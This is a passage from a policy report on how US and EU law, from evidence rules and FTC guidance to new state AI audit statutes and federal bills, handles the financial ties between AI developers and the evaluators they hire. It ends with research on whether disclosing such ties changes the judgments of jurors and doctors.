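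An earlier version would have protected developers much more by creating a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for a developer whose system held a certificate at the time of the injury, as the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. A lenient certifier could then have decided many cases before anyone looked closely at its work. The enacted wording makes a hidden tie less dangerous and gives the injured person a clear reason to look for one.

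If a patient follows bad advice from an AI medical system and sues the developer, the developer may defend itself with a favourable audit. The patient's lawyer can then demand the developer's contracts with the auditor and its messages about renewing them, and can subpoena the auditor's own records. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Abel* (1984) that evidence of a witness's bias is almost always relevant, so a judge would probably let the jury hear any such evidence the lawyer found. If the developer introduced the audit report without calling its author, the Federal Rules of Evidence would still let the lawyer attack the author's credibility. California's state courts have similar rules.

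This could uncover more than *Giglio* would. The lawyer can ask about ties that no one at the developer considered important, and doesn't have to show in advance that they would change the verdict. But someone first has to be harmed, sue and ask the right questions. The Michigan litigation over unemployment claims showed how long that can take. A judge may also keep the documents confidential, and most civil cases settle before trial. A developer worried about an embarrassing cross-examination can leave the audit out of its defence. The evaluator's ties may then never become relevant, even though the same audit persuaded hospitals to buy the system.

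Connecticut has adopted a smaller scheme in HB 5222, which became law in May 2026 according to FastDemocracy (2026). The bill replaced a similar earlier version, which the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) described as a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department could approve up to five outside verifiers. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, calls the framework voluntary, so the "evidentiary support" a company gets by passing is an incentive to take part. How much that support matters will depend on how courts treat it. If a judge merely lets the jury consider the verification, the patient's lawyer can attack it as in California. If a judge instead requires the patient to disprove it, the verifier's ties would become much more important, and the patient would need to know about them early enough to respond.

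### Does advertising law already require disclosure?

The closest thing to an existing duty on developers comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Its endorsement guides, revised in 2023, call for clear disclosure of a "material connection", meaning a link between a seller and an endorser that people wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Organisations can be endorsers, and the connection need not be a fee. The guides list free products and early access to a product as possible examples, much like what many AI evaluators receive.

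One of the FTC's examples closely resembles commissioned AI evaluation. A drug company pays much of the cost of research on its product, but an outside organisation designs and runs the study. The company then advertises the results as that organisation's findings. The FTC says the company should disclose the funding, even though it did not control the research, because consumers might give the results less weight if they knew. The same reasoning would seem to apply if a developer's sales page quoted a paid evaluator's conclusion that its model was safe.

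The guides are not binding law, so in court the FTC would have to prove that the omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. It would not have to prove that the developer intended to mislead. A safety team that wrote "no other relationship" because it didn't know about the sales team's deal could therefore have deceived its customers in the legal sense. This is the nearest equivalent in business law to Burger's remark about "negligence or design". But the FTC can generally seek civil penalties for a violation of one of its rules only if the business knew, or should be taken to have known, that its conduct was unlawful. A first careless omission would probably lead to an order to stop.

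The FTC also has a binding rule on reviews, in force since October 2024. One provision forbids a business to present an organisation that it owns, controls or operates as a source of independent reviews of its own products. The FTC had already acted against this practice under its general powers in 2017, when it settled a case against two brothers who sold trampolines online and promoted them through supposedly independent groups they ran themselves, including one called Trampoline Safety of America. A developer that set up its own "institute" to praise its models would face the same problem. But Anthropic does not own, control or operate Accenture, and a right to redact a report probably does not amount to control of the organisation that wrote it. For most real evaluators, the endorsement guides matter more than the review rule.

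Advertising law leaves much uncovered. A technical report for researchers and regulators may not count as advertising, even if its conclusions later reach customers through the press. A developer could argue that customers already expect it to pay for its evaluations, although few would expect it to be able to veto publication. The FTC Act mostly covers for-profit businesses, so the FTC could act against a developer that misused a nonprofit's report, but probably not against the nonprofit. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act, though some can sue under state consumer laws, whose requirements vary.

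### The First Amendment and compelled disclosure

A broader duty would force developers or evaluators to publish facts, and the First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech. The leading case in favour of disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld Ohio's reprimand for this omission. The Court held that states may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their terms of service, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

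A statement that a developer paid for an evaluation and could cut passages from it seems to fit this description, since it is factual, short and easy to check. Supporters of a disclosure law could also cite *American Meat Institute v. Department of Agriculture* (2014), in which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld country-of-origin labels on meat and ruled that the government may require disclosures for reasons other than preventing deception.

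Opponents would start with *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, and required unlicensed centres to state in their advertisements that they had no medical licence. The Supreme Court ruled against both requirements, five to four. It reasoned that the licensed clinics' notice described the state's services rather than their own, and concerned a highly controversial subject. The unlicensed centres' notice was factual, but California had not shown that the problem it addressed was real, and a two-word advertisement might have had to carry a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. The majority said it was not questioning ordinary factual disclosures about commercial products.

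A carefully drafted AI law could avoid both problems. It would cover the developer's own contracts, legislators could cite the FrontierMath affair as a concrete example of readers being misled, and they could easily keep the required statement short. Developers' better argument is that a safety report isn't an advertisement. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the same Washington court refused to apply *Zauderer* outside advertising and labels at the point of sale. It struck down a requirement that companies publicly describe certain products as not found to be "conflict free", a phrase the judges thought carried moral blame. A law that made a developer declare its evaluation "not independent" would invite the same objection. Requiring the developer to disclose the fee and the terms on publication would be safer, because readers could then judge the evaluation's independence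 for themselves.

Recent rulings on California's disclosure laws also suggest that courts distinguish facts from opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that large social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because it considered that this forced them to take positions on contested questions. In November 2025 the same court blocked a California law on reporting the financial risks of climate change, pending an appeal, but declined to block a companion law on reporting emissions. It did not explain why it treated the two laws differently. Still, a duty to report a payment seems much closer to reporting emissions than to defining disinformation.

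A disclosure duty on evaluators themselves would be harder to defend, since much of their work is research and commentary rather than commerce. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of earlier collections had reached the charities. The Court suggested that the state could instead publish the financial forms that fundraisers filed. By analogy, a public register of evaluators' ties may be legally safer than a compulsory statement in every report, although fewer readers would see the register.

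Nonprofit evaluators could raise a further objection on behalf of their donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep them confidential. It held that California had demanded far more than it needed. A law requiring METR to name every large donor could be challenged on the same ground. A law limited to donors with a substantial stake in a developer that METR assesses would be much more likely to survive, and it would provide the information missing from METR's present list.

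### What would need a statute

A regulator that hires AI evaluators can adopt a policy like FERC's now, without new legislation, and could improve on it by also covering what its purchasing office knows. Congress would have to legislate for the protection to survive a change of president or to apply at agencies that don't want it.

The FTC can already challenge a developer's misleading use of an evaluation in marketing, even if the developer didn't intend to mislead anyone. A legislature would have to create any general duty that requires developers to publish ties alongside safety reports before anyone is harmed or asks about them. It would also have to decide whether the duty covers nonprofit evaluators and which personal interests, such as a researcher's shares, they must look for.

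The remedy would need legislation too. Under *Giglio*, a court can overturn a conviction, but no court can order the public to stop believing a safety report. SB 813 and HB 5222 offer a possible substitute because they attach a legal advantage to an evaluation. A statute could withdraw that advantage when the developer has failed to disclose an important tie, without requiring proof that anyone hid it on purpose.

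## What do AI laws and standards already require?

In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws that restrict the ties between AI companies and the auditors they hire. Illinois also requires developers to publish some of the ties it still allows. Neither state requires anyone to disclose the auditor's fee or contract terms. Both laws mainly concern auditors who check legal compliance, and they mostly don't cover evaluators who test what a model can do, such as METR.

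### Illinois makes auditors list their staff's conflicts

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315 as a significant step beyond the AI safety laws of California and New York because it makes developers hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

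Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the rules for these audits. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and met the section's other requirements, but doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe.

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on what the auditor finds.

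The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares must count, so Anthropic could not hire Goodfire while it kept its investment there. OpenAI could, because the ban doesn't cover stakes held by a competitor. A court might count Accenture's consulting income from Claude as a financial interest in Anthropic. But it might instead decide that the phrase means ownership, because the same paragraph allows fees, so not every commercial payment can be a forbidden interest. On that reading, the Act would allow a consulting partnership worth far more than the audit.

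The ban on payment by result doesn't solve the renewal problem either, because a developer can switch auditors after a critical report. The Act doesn't require developers to rotate auditors or to commit to one for several years.

Its disclosure clause is more useful. The audit report must list everyone who worked on the audit, describe any conflicts of interest they have, and explain how the auditor manages them. The lead auditor must sign the report. If a researcher on the audit had kept shares from an old job at the developer, the report would almost certainly have to disclose them, even though they would not show up in either company's accounts.

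The clause covers conflicts of interest among the audit's personnel but doesn't mention those of the firm. A consulting partnership may therefore go unreported if it doesn't count as a financial interest. The auditor also doesn't have to disclose its fee, free computing credits, plans for future work, or any right of the developer to comment on drafts. The developer may bar the auditor from taking notes or copying documents, and may require it to work on the developer's premises. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed, but doesn't have to mention these restrictions.

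### What reaches the public in Illinois

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post it on its website with a summary, and send copies to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It may first remove material as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. An auditor's shareholding is unlikely to be a trade secret, so the list of conflicts should stay in the report, although a developer might cite privacy law to withhold names.

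State officials can ask to see the report, but under the Act their access is subject to the same redactions, so they would struggle to tell whether the developer had removed too much. Bagley found the contracts of the witnesses against him through a freedom of information request, but Illinois's freedom of information law wouldn't require officials to release the full report or the auditor's working papers, even if they obtained them.

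SB 315 does even less about evaluators who are not auditors. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. Anthropic could name METR and Accenture in its summary without mentioning that it pays one and gives the other free tokens.

Illinois collects more information about developers' owners. A privately held developer must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, and who did during the previous five years. Comparing that list with an evaluator's donors might reveal the kind of tie that METR's and Epoch's disclosures leave out, at least for the largest investors. But the Act doesn't clearly require the state to publish the owners' names.

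### When does good faith excuse a developer in Illinois?

A developer that breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty section doesn't mention auditors, so an audit firm that hid an employee's shares would face no penalty under it.

The Act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they comply with their own frameworks. It excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still be a violation. Golden might well have qualified for this exception, because he asked the previous lawyer about immunity before he addressed Giglio's jury. If a court accepted that a statement about the auditor is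 a statement about managing risk, a safety team that wrote "no other relationship" without asking its own sales department probably would not qualify.

The exception applies only to these statements. The penalty section also covers a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", with no good-faith defence. Suppose an auditor left an employee's shares out of its report and the developer posted the report without knowing about them. The attorney general could argue that the document didn't comply with the Act and that the developer's ignorance was irrelevant. This would be close to the *Giglio* duty, because the auditor's knowledge would count against the developer. The developer would reply that its duty was to post the report it received, which seems at least as plausible. No court will have to choose between these readings before 2028.

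These clauses all have the same wording in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, an official version from before the law's final passage. Legislators therefore did not weaken the rules on audits, redactions, false statements or penalties after that version.

### California restricts ties but reveals little about them

Under California's AB 1405, nobody may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would usually not qualify.

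A registered auditor must not audit a company if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. Because the rule includes business ties, it would probably cover a large consulting partnership that the Illinois ban might not.

The law also forbids auditors to check their own work, and it excludes anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months from the audit. People taking part in an audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company during it. This last rule would have applied to the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during a METR assessment, if the assessment had been a covered audit.

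Earlier drafts were stricter in some respects. One version, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would have banned auditors from having any financial interest in the company apart from the audit fee, whether or not it seemed likely to impair their judgement. Drafts also would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can accept a job the day after the audit ends if nobody discussed it beforehand, and a prior discussion would be very hard to prove.

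AB 1405 requires almost no disclosure of the ties it permits. The audit report must cover the scope, the results, the limitations and any material gaps in the auditor's access, but it need not disclose the fee or the auditor's conflicts. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it. A public register will show each auditor's qualifications, services and procedures, but not its clients, owners or income. An auditor that earned half its income from one developer could decide, perhaps sincerely, that this didn't affect its judgement, and readers wouldn't have the information to judge for themselves.

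Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead of AB 1405's. If the agency finds that one of them has violated the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. Other auditors who violate it can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general. The law doesn't require proof that the auditor meant to break it, but the agency must first give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. This seems a sensible way to handle a careless mistake, though a reader who relied on the audit in the meantime might never hear about the mistake.

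SB 813, the companion law on IVOs, gives the same agency until 2028 to write the criteria for designating them. The enacted text on GovBuddy allows IVOs to accept "reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess but forbids payment that depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether an IVO depends on the company for its operations or management, and whether the company controls the IVO's conclusions.

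The limit on rates could prevent a developer from disguising a reward as a generous fee. But IVOs don't have to publish what they charge, and with so few evaluators of frontier models, a market rate may be hard to establish. Publishing the fees would help the agency enforce the limit.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on any funding changes relevant to its independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, and the IVO may redact trade secrets. An IVO that depended on a single developer for funding from the start would have no change to report. The agency might have learned of this dependence from the IVO's application, but the law doesn't clearly require anyone to make that information public.

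The agency's procedures for suspending IVOs must take account of conflicts that impair independence and of material misrepresentations in required disclosures. The text doesn't limit these misrepresentations to deliberate ones. Companies don't have to use an IVO, but a jury may consider an audit that met a recognised standard. An IVO that lost its designation would therefore lose most of what the scheme gives it.

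Suppose a firm charges a developer $500,000 for an audit and also earns $5 million a year helping clients use the developer's products. The firm has agreed to let the developer comment on drafts, and one member of the audit team owns shares in the developer. In Illinois, the published report would have to mention the shares, but the consulting would either disqualify the firm or not have to be mentioned. In California, either the consulting or the shares might disqualify the firm, but if the firm judged them harmless, it would not have to tell readers about them. Neither state would require the firm to reveal the fee or the agreement about drafts.

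### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed rules on evaluators' income of the federal proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with sponsors from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the version Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. His co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version, so some terms may have changed.

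The July bill would require an annual compliance audit of large developers, on terms that largely copy Illinois's, including the undefined ban on financial interests, the rule on fees and the list of staff conflicts. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO to report at least every six months on whether they were controlling catastrophic risks adequately.

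These IVOs would have to report their funding sources and revenue to the Commerce Department, and check their staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. The department would write the detailed rules within 180 days. The revenue reports could show how much an evaluator depended on one client, which neither Illinois nor California requires anyone to reveal. But the bill doesn't require the department to publish the funding reports.

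It also handles redactions and access restrictions better. The IVO would send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not remove anything before officials saw it. Officials could demand the full text and supporting material, and could obtain a review of any overbroad redaction in the public version. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access, so readers ought to find out if a developer's ban on note-taking seriously hampered the assessment.

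The bill is less demanding about what evaluators know. The IVO's lead partner would have to certify that the IVO had no conflicts of interest and that the report omitted nothing material, but the bill forbids an IVO only from "knowingly" making a material misrepresentation or omission. If a partner signed the certificate unaware that a colleague in another office was negotiating a consulting contract with the developer, the partner would be in Golden's position, but the IVO might not have broken this rule. The department could still revoke the IVO's licence if the contract compromised its independence.

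Developers would face a stricter rule. They could owe up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in the report they must file after each assessment, and the clause does not explicitly require that they knew of the error. It is odd to excuse an evaluator's ignorance of its own contracts while holding a developer liable for an honest omission.

IVOs would also be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until a court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. Those documents might include the contracts that would reveal the evaluator's motive.

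The FRONTIER Act developed from a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), which already included audits and assessments by IVOs. IAPP's *A View from DC* reported that the draft would have required two audits a year and protected IVOs from liability. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private IVOs could adapt more quickly than a federal regulator. It also said that state attorneys general would have access to all non-public information produced under the draft's audit and verification rules, so that enforcement would not depend on the federal government alone.

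The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Developers would have no evaluation fee to disclose, but an official who owned shares in the company or hoped to work there could still be biased. Anthropic's draft bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government would therefore have no licence to withdraw if an evaluator hid a tie.

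### The European code and the voluntary standards

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers a kind of evaluator that the American state laws mostly miss. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In Appendix 3.5, signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

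Signatories also promise not to store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without permission. This addresses part of the problem in the FrontierMath affair by making it harder for a developer to learn the test from an evaluator's runs. The appendix's qualifications for evaluators cover expertise, information security and the protection of confidential material. Developers must give the EU's AI Office any external reports that confidentiality permits, and explain why they chose the evaluator. The appendix does not require them to publish the fee or the contract.

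The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the AI Act "intentionally or negligently". The wording is close to Burger's in *Giglio*, but its effect is different because the Commission must establish at least negligence before it imposes a fine. That requirement is reasonable for a penalty of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Evaluators have also set voluntary standards for themselves, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency that an outside evaluation needs. Kalkar and colleagues see a growing consensus on such conditions but little discussion of the institutions that would make sure evaluators and developers meet them. Without those institutions, an evaluator that breaks a voluntary standard mainly risks its reputation.

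*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) makes recommendations on auditors' equity and on registers of conflicts. A register would be especially useful for personal ties, because an evaluator could check it before choosing a team instead of discovering a conflict while writing the report. It would need regular updates, since a person can buy shares or start talking to a recruiter halfway through an assessment.

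### Are these rules premature?

Business groups have mostly argued that the states are regulating a profession that barely exists. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed SB 813 in a letter two weeks before it became law. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before deciding who may provide it. It also complained that the bill did not require IVOs to have a minimum amount of experience, be accredited, or show that their methods had been independently validated.

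In its complaint about qualifications, the group rightly pointed out that customers and courts may trust an organisation simply because the state has designated it. They may then stop asking who pays it. Under SB 813, they have some reason for that trust before they have any information about the IVO's income.

But some of the vagueness resulted from a change that the Business Software Alliance welcomed. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version would have created a commission to write standards for auditors. Legislators removed the commission in August, and the group praised the removal in the same letter in which it objected that nobody had clearly been given the job of identifying standards. The group would prefer developers to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems, which may well be useful but doesn't give outsiders an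 independent check.

The same group had opposed AB 1405 a year earlier in a letter to a state senate committee (Business Software Alliance, 2025). At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce also called that bill premature and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. That is a fair goal, but the comparison doesn't really answer the Chamber's objection, because AI doesn't yet have an equivalent of detailed accounting standards.

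Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, supported the two California bills as complementary and lasting measures. They complement each other in one respect, because AB 1405 regulates everyone who performs a covered audit and SB 813 creates a designation for those with proven expertise in assessing risk, but neither bill covers what the other leaves out about fees.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act put more faith in competition. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that fixed rules can't keep up with AI and called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. As with credit ratings, competition is unlikely to help unless readers can see how evaluators win their business. The July bill's immunity clause also weakens the accountability Freedman wants. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it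 had approved proved inadequately controlled, but most people harmed could not sue the IVO.

The argument that regulation is premature applies much less to disclosure than to licensing. Experts may need years to agree on how to measure a model's dangers, but a developer already knows what it paid its evaluator and whether it could edit the report.

### Who must disclose what

The first three rows below cover enacted laws. The FRONTIER Act rows describe the July 2026 bill. The EU fines apply to breaches of the AI Act, since the code is voluntary.

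| Rule | Who discloses | What they disclose | To whom | Does fault matter? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor, in a report the developer posts | Conflicts of the audit staff and how the auditor manages them | The public and state officials, after redactions | Good faith and reasonableness excuse false statements about risk; the Act has no such defence for an incomplete report | Developer pays up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
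| California AB 1405 | Auditor | Its qualifications and procedures; the scope, results and limits of the audit | The public, through a register; only the audited company gets the report | No, but the auditor may correct the problem first | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| California SB 813 | IVO | Changes in funding relevant to its independence | State agency and Legislature | The text doesn't require intent | Suspension or loss of designation |
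| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Auditor, in a report the developer posts | Conflicts of the audit staff and how the auditor manages them | The public and officials, after redactions | The bill has no good-faith defence for an incomplete audit report | Developer pays up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | IVO | Funding sources and revenue; a certificate that it has no conflicts | Commerce Department; the public sees a redacted assessment | The bill forbids only knowing misstatements by an IVO | Loss of licence |
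| EU code, Appendix 3.5 | Developer | External reports and its reasons for choosing the evaluator | EU AI Office | Yes, a fine requires intent or negligence | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

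## Does disclosing a tie change what readers and evaluators do?

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to list their staff's conflicts of interest in public reports. The list will do some good if readers become more careful when they see that an auditor owns shares in the developer, or if auditors avoid such ties so they don't have to disclose them. Researchers have looked for both effects in other settings, from mock trials to medical journals. Some found that disclosure changed nothing, and a few found that it made matters worse.

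### Jurors who learn about a deal

The *Giglio* duty rests on the assumption that jurors will judge a witness differently once they know what the witness stands to gain. Psychologists test this with mock trials. Volunteers read or watch the same case, only some learn that a witness has a deal, and everyone gives a verdict.

A team led by Jeffrey Neuschatz published the first such experiments in 2008. *Juror Perceptions of Incentivized Informant Testimony* (Shaw, 2021) describes how 168 students and 177 other adults read a short transcript of a murder trial. In most versions, a witness testified that the defendant had confessed. Some readers also learned that the witness was getting five years off a prison sentence or, for an ordinary member of the community, a $10,000 reward.

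Reading the testimony raised the share of people who voted to convict from about 31% to about 65%. Mentioning the reward in the transcript made no significant difference. The conviction rate went from 76% to 71% among students and from 53% to 58% among the other adults.

Readers might have suspected a deal even when the transcript didn't mention one. The team therefore ran another experiment, with 254 students, in which some witnesses denied having a deal. The verdicts still didn't change significantly. These students rated a rewarded witness as more self-interested but no less truthful, so they seem to have noticed the motive without concluding that the witness might be lying.

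The team suggested that jurors were making the "fundamental attribution error", a tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. Shaw doubts this, partly because the evidence for it depends on how researchers sorted the jurors' written answers. Shaw adds that the experiments may have been too small to detect an effect. If knowing about a deal lowers the conviction rate from 50% to 40%, an experiment that compares 72 people who know about the deal with 72 who don't, as the student part of the 2008 study roughly did, would find a statistically significant difference only about 23% of the time.

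Later experiments had mixed results. Neuschatz's team found no effect in two more studies in 2012, as did Jenkins and colleagues (2021), who used a bank robbery case instead of a murder case. But Maeder and Pica (2014) and Maeder and Yamamoto (2017) found that jurors convicted less often when they knew about a deal. Shaw then ran a larger experiment and found the same.

| Experiment | People compared | Convicted without a known deal | Convicted with a known deal |
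|---|---|---|---|
| Neuschatz's team, 2008, students | 144 | 76% | 71% |
| Neuschatz's team, 2008, other adults | 152 | 53% | 58% |
| Neuschatz's team, 2008, follow-up | 152 | 73% | 80% |
| Neuschatz's team, 2012, first study | 148 | 71% | 70% |
| Neuschatz's team, 2012, second study | 204 | 66% | 70% |
| Maeder and Pica | 128 | 63% | 39% |
| Maeder and Yamamoto | 500 | 44% | 35% |
| Shaw | 528 | 49% | 39% |

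Some of the figures for 2008 and 2012 are Shaw's estimates. In the small experiments, the change in the conviction rate ranged from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of seven, which is about the spread that chance could produce in groups of this size. Both experiments with 500 or more people found a fall of roughly ten points. The best guess is therefore that learning about a deal lowers convictions moderately.

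Shaw's experiment is also the most realistic, because its 886 participants watched a video of the trial instead of reading about it. The informant was a prisoner, and the experiment varied what reward, if any, the prisoner received.

| What the participants heard | Convicted |
|---|---|
| No informant | 27% |
| An informant who said he had no deal | 49% |
| An informant who hoped for leniency | 40% |
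| An informant getting one year off a 20-year sentence | 43% |
| An informant getting ten years off a 20-year sentence | 35% |

The informant who denied having a deal raised the conviction rate by about 23 points. When he admitted to a ten-year reduction, the rate was about 15 points lower, which removed about two-thirds of that increase. Admitting to a one-year reduction did not significantly lower the rate, but the one-year and ten-year deals did not differ significantly either. Shaw concluded in the dissertation that jurors respond to the presence of a deal but not to its size. *Juror perceptions of incentivized informant testimony* (Shaw, Lynch and Scurich, 2024), the published version, concluded more cautiously that jurors may take a deal into account only when it is substantial.

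The informant who hoped for leniency is the closest match for an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract. Participants found him significantly less credible than the informant with no deal. They also convicted less often, although that difference could have been due to chance. These results mildly support a rule that covers expectations as well as firm promises.

Telling jurors about a witness's motive may be less effective than giving them a specific reason to doubt the testimony. *Sometimes the Snitch Recants* (Heath, Stein and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment in which a defence lawyer's remarks about an informant's ulterior motives did not reduce guilty verdicts. Verdicts did shift when the lawyer pointed out inconsistencies in the testimony or offered another explanation for how the informant knew about the crime. Warnings from the judge and testimony from experts on informants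 also did not reduce convictions in the studies it reviews.

In two experiments reported by Street (2023), neither a legal nor an illegal incentive changed jurors' verdicts, although in one experiment the type of incentive changed what jurors thought of the informant. Street suggests that jurors may go on believing a rewarded witness because they assume a prosecutor wouldn't call a witness who was lying. A buyer could likewise assume that a state wouldn't approve an evaluator it couldn't trust.

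Most of these participants decided alone, whereas real jurors talk to each other first. Golding, Neuschatz and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Jailhouse Informant Testimony on Jury Deliberation*, had 291 students deliberate in groups of five or six. Their discussions focused on the informant's testimony, and people who had first voted guilty were more likely to change their minds than people who had first voted not guilty. Someone reading an evaluation alone doesn't have the help of such a discussion.

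In real trials, jurors often don't hear about the incentive. *The truth about snitches* (Neuschatz, DeLoach and colleagues, 2021) examined 22 trials of defendants who were later cleared by DNA evidence. Of the 53 informants who testified, most denied receiving an incentive. According to Heath and colleagues, only 12.5% admitted to one. Some of the denials may have been technically true, because informants often expect a reward that nobody has explicitly promised.

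### How often do prosecutors fail to disclose?

Nobody knows how often prosecutors break their duty to disclose, because defendants can't complain about evidence they never learn of. The best records come from the National Registry of Exonerations, a university project that collects cases in which the authorities cleared a convicted person because of new evidence of innocence.

In *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, Gross, Possley and colleagues (2021) found that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of the National Registry of Exonerations' first 2,400 cases, more than any other type of misconduct. More recent figures are higher. The Registry's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) recorded a failure to disclose such evidence in 95 of that year's 147 exonerations, or 65%. An extract from the following year's report in Levy (2026), *April 29; National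 Registry*, gives 55 of roughly 97 cases.

These figures come from exonerations, which are a tiny and unusual group of cases, and hidden evidence is often the reason a court reopens one. They therefore don't show that prosecutors hide evidence in half of all trials. Police officers did much of the concealing, and they and others hid many kinds of evidence besides deals with witnesses. In other ways the figures may be too low. According to Criminal Legal News, the 2021 report counted only misconduct that contributed to a conviction, so it left out omissions that made no difference. Samuel Gross, the report's lead author, said in a statement from the UCI School of Social Ecology that most wrongful convictions never come to light.

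The figures show at least that officials have continued to conceal important evidence despite decades under a constitutional duty to disclose it. One likely reason is that they are rarely punished. Gross and colleagues found that discipline was uncommon for every type of official, especially prosecutors. A court may order a new trial many years later, when the prosecutor has moved on.

To improve compliance, Texas has required prosecutors since 2017 to track their use of jailhouse informants and any benefits they offer them. Shaw notes that this still depends on prosecutors recording and disclosing the information themselves, since the law created no new oversight or shared database. Relying on a developer to keep its own list of ties to evaluators would pose the same problem.

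### Doctors and journal reviewers

Doctors and scientists ought to be better than jurors at using a disclosure, because they know how bias can enter a study. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. The summaries varied in the quality of the trial and in the funder listed: a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the main US government funder of medical research), or none.

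The doctors trusted well-designed trials more than weak ones. When a summary named a drug company as the funder, they rated the trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug than when it named no funder. Compared with government funding, company funding roughly halved the odds that a doctor would report greater willingness to prescribe.

Disclosure can clearly change expert readers' judgments, but it may not make them more accurate. The doctors marked down company-funded trials by about the same amount whether the design was excellent or poor. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, argued in an accompanying editorial that readers should judge a trial by its design and data. He had a point, because a doctor who distrusts a good trial may withhold a useful drug. But the funder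 may have influenced parts of the trial that readers can't see. The right discount for company funding is probably larger than zero, but smaller when a trial is easy to check.

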